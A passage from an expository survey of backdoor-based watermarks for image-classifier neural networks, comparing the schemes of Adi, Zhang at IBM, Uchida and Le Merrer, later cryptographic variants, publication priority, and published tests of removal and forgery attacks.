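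Ordinary verification also makes the key unsafe to reuse, as it does in Uchida's scheme, because the owner has to show the judge the trigger set. Adi's team call their scheme "privately verifiable" because it relies on the judge to keep the key secret. The suspect's service also sees the trigger images when the judge sends them. An owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal a new one each time, but embedding too many would reduce the model's accuracy.

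To let an owner prove ownership publicly any number of times, Adi and his coauthors outline a protocol based on a zero-knowledge argument, a technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The difficulty is that a person has to see the images to check that their labels are wrong. The owner therefore commits to a larger trigger set and opens about half of it for inspection. A hash of the commitments determines which half, so the owner cannot choose. If a cheating owner includes correctly labelled images, each has an even chance of being opened, and the chance that 20 of them all stay unopened is about one in a million.

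The owner trains only the unopened half into the model. To prove ownership later, the owner and the verifier turn the whole check, including the model, into a logical circuit. The owner then proves that they know secret inputs that make the circuit output 1. This keeps the remaining triggers secret, but the verifier needs the model's weights to build the circuit, so public verification in this form is white-box.

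Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of this proof as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) presents a zero-knowledge proof for DeepSigns, a different watermark stored in a particular layer of the network. Any third party can check the proof without learning the key. But the proof assumes that the owner follows the protocol, so it does not deal with false claims of ownership.

### Later cryptographic versions

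Choi and colleagues make trigger sets harder to forge by removing the owner's freedom to choose them. In ChainMarks, each trigger is a block of noise the size of an image. The owner hashes a secret seed to get the last trigger, then hashes each trigger to get the one before it. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit per trigger. A forger who adjusts a trigger to get the right label breaks the chain. This should also stop the forgeries of Liu and colleagues, which depend on altering images freely. The owner can reveal the first triggers and keep the later ones for another dispute, since nobody can run the hash backwards to find them.

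In their tests, an attacker who optimised fake triggers for a finished model defeated Adi's scheme but not ChainMarks. The comparison is a little unfair to Adi, because commitments published before the model's release would show that the fake triggers came later. ChainMarks mainly helps when no reliable timestamp exists. It still relies on a trusted verifier, and both schemes failed when the attacker used transfer learning.

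Choi's team also argue that 14 matches out of 100 are enough to prove ownership of a CIFAR-10 model, with less than one chance in ten million of a false claim. Their finding about noise makes this doubtful. If the model assigns nearly all random inputs to one class, a false claimant will match about as many triggers as their signature has digits for that class. A random signature has ten such digits on average, but about one in eight has 14 or more. A judge should ask for far more matches, which an unaltered copy would easily provide.

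Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, moved the mark out of the network. They run a small signature-checking circuit beside the classifier. If a trigger image arrives with a valid signature from the owner, the circuit replaces the network's output with a preset wrong label. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged. With valid signatures, the combined model gave all 100 trigger labels. Without them, it gave 14% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The circuit can also give each customer's copy different trigger labels, so the owner can trace a leaked copy.

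Fine-tuning cannot weaken Ngo and colleagues' mark because it does not depend on the network's weights. They prove this, but the proof assumes that the circuit stays in place and that outsiders can only query the model. Their scenario includes theft by malware or by an insider, and a thief who has the files could delete the circuit and keep the classifier. Adi's mark is less certain to survive fine-tuning, but it is harder to cut out. Ngo's team also acknowledge that their watermark does not protect against someone who trains a surrogate on the model's answers. They still need an auditor to hold the triggers and signatures.

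*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a stronger guarantee against forgery is possible for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with restrictions on the later layers. The trainer chooses the matrix so that adding a certain secret vector to any input barely changes the output. To prove ownership, the trainer reveals the vector, and a verifier checks with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for the vector as for an input of zeros.

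Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a vector, even with all of the model's weights. This stops the forger who defeats an uncommitted version of Adi's scheme, and it doesn't require a timestamp. Bogdanov and colleagues say zero-knowledge proofs could make the evidence reusable, and they expect these proofs to be practical because the check is simple. But the verifier needs the model's numerical outputs, not just its labels. The ownership theorem also covers only forgery, not removal of the mark by a thief who changes the model.

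## Zhang's trigger images at IBM, who published first, and later tests of the four

Adi's trigger images are unrelated to one another, and each has its own random label. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Molloy and colleagues, 2018), Jialong Zhang and six colleagues at IBM also used a backdoor as a watermark, but they trained the model to associate a single pattern with a single wrong label. Four of the seven are also the inventors on IBM's patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the method step by step.

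### Three kinds of trigger

The owner assigns a wrong label, such as "airplane", to one of three kinds of trigger image. A content trigger is a training image with something meaningful added, such as a photograph of a car with the word "TEST" printed on it. An unrelated trigger is an image from a different task, such as a handwritten 1 shown to a model that classifies vehicles and animals. A noise trigger is a training image with a fixed pattern of random noise laid over it.

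To embed a content trigger, the owner copies some car photographs from the training data, prints the word on the copies and relabels them "airplane". The model then trains on the originals and the copies together, and it can match both sets of labels only by associating the word with the airplane class. Noise triggers work the same way. With unrelated triggers, the model learns to put handwritten 1s in the same class as real airplanes.

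To check a suspect service, the owner sends it trigger images and sees whether it answers "airplane". One version of the test in the patent adds a second query without the trigger, which the service should answer correctly. This makes the test convincing for content triggers, because an independently trained model that recognises a car is unlikely to call the same car an airplane once "TEST" is printed on it.

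Zhang's team tested the scheme on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported that it verified ownership in 100% of cases without reducing accuracy on normal inputs. Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, reprint some of the paper's figures. They also trained unmarked models and recorded how often these gave the trigger label by coincidence, taking the highest rate as the level a mark has to beat:

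| Data and trigger | Accuracy when marked | Trigger labels matched | Accuracy after 90% pruning | Trigger labels matched after pruning | Matched by an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, content | 99.46% | 100% | 97.03% | 99.95% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, noise | 99.41% | 100% | 95.19% | 99.55% | 6% |
| MNIST, unrelated | 99.43% | 100% | 93.55% | 99.9% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, content | 78.41% | 99.93% | 64.9% | 99.47% | 5% |
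| CIFAR-10, noise | 78.49% | 100% | 59.29% | 65.13% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 78.12% | 99.86% | 62.15% | 10.93% | 52% |

The reprint leaves out the accuracy of Zhang's own unmarked models and the results of his fine-tuning tests. Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2018) compare marked and unmarked models in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*. They rebuilt the scheme on four networks, and marking changed the accuracy of each by less than one percentage point.

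On MNIST, the marks survived heavy pruning almost intact. On CIFAR-10, only the content mark did, and the unrelated mark fell below the level that an unmarked model might reach. But pruning lowered the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, so a thief would have little use for the pruned models.

The last column of the table shows that one query is not enough to detect a copy, although Gu and colleagues write that it is. At its worst point in training, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model labeled about half of the handwritten 1s "airplane". Sending more of them would not help much, because the images look alike and share a label, so a model that mistakes one for an airplane will probably mistake many others too. Adi's watermark avoids this problem by giving its trigger images random labels.

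Noise triggers have a different weakness. Gu and colleagues note that the model may memorise the particular noise or learn to respond to any similar noise. In the second case, a customer with grainy photographs could get wrong answers, and a rival could trigger the watermark with their own noise.

### One rule or a hundred separate answers

Zhang's key is a rule, so a single example may reveal it. Anyone who sees a car with "TEST" on it labelled "airplane" can guess what the other content triggers look like, and then block such images or train the model to ignore the word. Someone who learns that one of Adi's abstract images is labelled "automobile" still knows nothing about the other 99.

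Adi's public verification protocol depends on this independence because the owner opens about half of the trigger set. With content triggers, the opened half would reveal the rest.

Random labels can also carry a message. A hundred labels from ten classes can hold about 332 bits, enough for an encrypted customer number, which is why Lukas and colleagues class Adi's mark as multi-bit and Zhang's as zero-bit. The advantage of a rule is that the owner can make a new trigger from any photograph of a car, so a thief cannot escape detection just by blocking a list of known images.

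Zhang's team tested whether attackers could recover the key through model inversion, which tries to reconstruct typical inputs from a trained model, and reported that the marks withstood it. Lee and colleagues list the paper among those that tested forged keys, presumably because of this experiment.

But a forger can do without the owner's key by searching for odd images that the finished model already classifies as "airplane" and presenting them as unrelated triggers of his own. The patent contains no step to prevent this, such as a commitment, a timestamp or a check on how the claimant chose the images. An owner could add a commitment, as with Uchida's scheme.

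Lee and colleagues suggest another way to settle such disputes. A judge could ask both sides for a working version of the model without any watermark, which a thief with only the marked copy could not supply. This would suit an owner who marked a finished model and kept the original, but an owner who added the mark from the start would have to train the model again without it.

### Who published first

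The four schemes appeared within about 17 months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Uchida's preprint |
| November 2017 | Le Merrer's preprint |
| February 2018 | Adi's preprint |
| End of May 2018 | Zhang's paper |
| 4 June 2018 | IBM files its patent application |
| August 2018 | Adi's paper at USENIX Security, a computer security conference |
| 2 November 2021 | The US patent office grants IBM's patent |

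Adi's preprint came out about three months before Zhang's paper, but Zhang's team published at a conference first. Zhongshu Gu, one of Zhang's co-authors, lists the paper under the June 2018 meeting in Incheon of AsiaCCS, another security conference.

Several of these groups claimed to be first, but the claims are compatible because each concerns a different step. Uchida and colleagues wrote that they "formulate a new problem" and called their work the first attempt to embed a watermark in a deep neural network. Le Merrer's team claimed to be first in the black-box setting. *DeepSigns* (April 2018) described its method as the first general one for both white-box and black-box verification.

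On 20 July 2018, The Next Web's *IBM came up with a watermark for neural networks* presented IBM's method as a new way for developers to prove that a model is theirs. Marc Stoecklin, one of Zhang's co-authors, told VentureBeat that "for the first time" there was a robust way to prove that someone had stolen a model. VentureBeat pointed out that Uchida's team had proposed a watermark in 2017, and Stoecklin replied that earlier methods required access to the stolen model's parameters.

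That was true of Uchida's method, but Le Merrer's and Adi's preprints had already described checks that need only the model's answers. VentureBeat was therefore wrong to call IBM's use of queries unique. Stoecklin acknowledged that the method does not work on offline models and does not protect against someone who copies a model by querying it.

Adi's paper discusses Uchida's and Le Merrer's work but does not cite Zhang's. The team knew of Zhang's work by 9 August 2018, when Baum wrote in his blog post that a proposal by IBM researchers "follows a related approach". Timing may explain the omission, since conference authors usually submit their final text weeks before the meeting. IBM's patent lists Uchida's paper as its only non-patent reference, although Le Merrer's and Adi's preprints were already public when IBM applied.

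These dates don't show who had the idea first. Conference papers go through months of review, so Zhang's team must have done most of its work well before May 2018, perhaps before Adi's preprint appeared.

The two groups could also have reached the idea separately. Baum says his team built on BadNets, an earlier attack that hides a backdoor in an image classifier. In one demonstration, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made a classifier misread more than 90% of stop signs. Zhang's content trigger works in almost the same way. According to CIO Dive, Ian Molloy, another of Zhang's co-authors, remarked that the attack could become the defence. The same idea is behind Adi's title, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, but it was obvious to anybody who had read about backdoors and wanted to protect a model.

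### An early comparison by a rival team

In November 2018, Chen and colleagues published a test of all four schemes alongside DeepSigns, which several of them had helped develop. They used Uchida's published code and rebuilt the others from their papers. Each black-box key had 20 images. Since Zhang's paper gives no threshold for deciding that a model is marked, Chen's team required 80% of the labels to match.

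| Scheme | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (unmarked: 91.42%) | Pruning | Overwriting | False alarms on unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 91.63% | Survived a wide range | Failed | None |
| Le Merrer | 77.0% | Failed on a small CIFAR-10 network, did better on ImageNet | Failed on at least one network | Many |
| Adi | 91.36% | Failed on a small CIFAR-10 network, did better on ImageNet | Failed on at least one network | None |
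| Zhang | 91.65% | Noise mark did best on CIFAR-10, all three failed on ImageNet | Only the unrelated mark survived on every network | None |

Chen and colleagues concluded that DeepSigns performed best overall. One reason for caution is that they were involved in DeepSigns. Another is that they used a key of 20 images, a fifth of the size Adi used. They also write that Zhang's marks had consistently high detection after pruning on medium and large datasets, but a figure caption in the same paper lists detection as zero for all three marks on ImageNet. Two of the four error rates they give for overwriting Uchida's mark, 30.9% and 51.1%, are identical to figures in Uchida's and Nagai's own papers, so they may not be new measurements.

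The results for Le Merrer's scheme are the hardest to interpret. Chen's team blame the 14-point loss of accuracy on training with the key images alone, which an owner could avoid by mixing in ordinary images. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt the scheme for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 1.18 points. Chen's team also say that the false alarms occurred because adversarial examples transfer to other models. But Le Merrer's key uses the correct labels, so false alarms should occur when the examples fail to transfer. Either Chen's team are wrong about the cause or their version of the scheme differed from the original.

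### Removal tests by other researchers

Aiken and colleagues tried to remove Zhang's and Adi's marks without knowing the keys. Against Zhang's marks, they used data equal to 0.6% of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, the share of trigger images still given their assigned labels fell to 1.4% for content triggers, 0.5% for noise and 16% for unrelated images, all below the level of an unmarked model. The models' accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

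Adi's marks were harder to remove. Aiken's team reduced the matches from 100% to 7%, about what an unmarked model scores, using 10.8% as much data as the original training set. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points when the owner had added the mark after training, and by 7.1 points when the mark had been there from the start of training. This difference agrees with Adi's own fine-tuning tests.

Lukas and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering eleven schemes, including all four discussed here. Their attacks ranged from small changes to the model or its inputs to training a surrogate on its answers. The owner and the attacker could each choose the best settings for their method, and the attacker had correct labels for at most a third of the data. An attack succeeded if the mark fell below a threshold set with unmarked models while the model remained nearly as accurate.

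Each of the eleven schemes failed against at least one attack, but no single attack from the literature removed every mark. Lukas's team removed all the marks by combining attacks, while keeping the models' accuracy high. One of the new attacks targeted marks stored in the weights, like Uchida's.

This is a stricter test than some of the schemes were meant to pass. Lukas and colleagues list frontier stitching among the schemes that claim to resist any attack, but Le Merrer's team had limited their claim to copies of the model. An attack's running time also matters, because a slow attack does not contradict Adi's definition of security, which rules out only quick removal. Lukas's team recorded running times and called an attack fast if it took less than a quarter of the original training time.

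Lee and colleagues compared eleven trigger-set schemes, including Adi's, Le Merrer's and all three of Zhang's. They first checked which of six known kinds of attack each original paper had tried. Zhang's team had tried three, and Adi's and Le Merrer's teams had each tried two. None of them had tested whether the watermark survives in a surrogate model, or whether a service can avoid detection by recognising the trigger images.

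Lee's team then fine-tuned marked models for five datasets. The attacker had half of the test images and either did not know which scheme the owner had used, or knew the scheme but not the key. GTSRB is a collection of traffic signs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of trigger labels that still matched, first for the uninformed attacker and then for the informed one:

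| Scheme | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, content | 57 / 40 | 0 / 54 | 25 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 75 |
| Zhang, noise | 6 / 0 | 84 / 6 | 99 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 94 / 10 |
| Zhang, unrelated | 99 / 33 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 17 | 99 / 16 | 93 / 0 |
| Adi | 51 / 45 | 51 / 83 | 60 / 54 | 100 / 100 | 26 / 23 |
| Le Merrer | 35 / 14 | 79 / 8 | 24 / 12 | 66 / 6 | 13 / 2 |

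Zhang's unrelated triggers were the most durable against an attacker who didn't know the scheme, perhaps because the model had learned one simple rule from many examples. They lost most of that advantage when the attacker did know it. The traffic-sign model was the one exception, but Lee's team erased that mark too after changing the attacker's training data. Adi's mark was weaker against an uninformed attacker on most datasets, but knowing the scheme hardly helped the attacker remove it. That would make sense if unlearning one arbitrary image-label pair has little effect on the others.

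How bad these scores are for the owner depends on what share of the labels must match to prove ownership. Lee and colleagues say this threshold is hard to set. They count an attack as successful only if the model loses no more than 5% of its accuracy. By that standard, the uninformed attacker succeeded against 19 of the 55 models with a threshold of 10%, and against 36 with a threshold of 80%.

A low threshold is defensible for Adi's scheme. After the informed attack, the CIFAR-10 model still matched 54 of 100 labels. It would fail Adi's test with a 90% threshold, but if the labels were random, an independently trained model would match that many by luck less than once in 10²⁷ attempts. The same reasoning does not work for Zhang's unrelated mark, which matched 17% on CIFAR-10, because an independently trained model can score higher than that just by tending to classify such images as airplanes.

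A low threshold does not help if the service deliberately mislabels the trigger images. In Lee's tests, all eleven schemes were vulnerable to services that recognised unusual inputs and returned random labels for them. The owner then cannot detect the mark through queries, even if it is fully intact in the stolen model. Uchida's mark avoids this problem because the verifier reads the weights.
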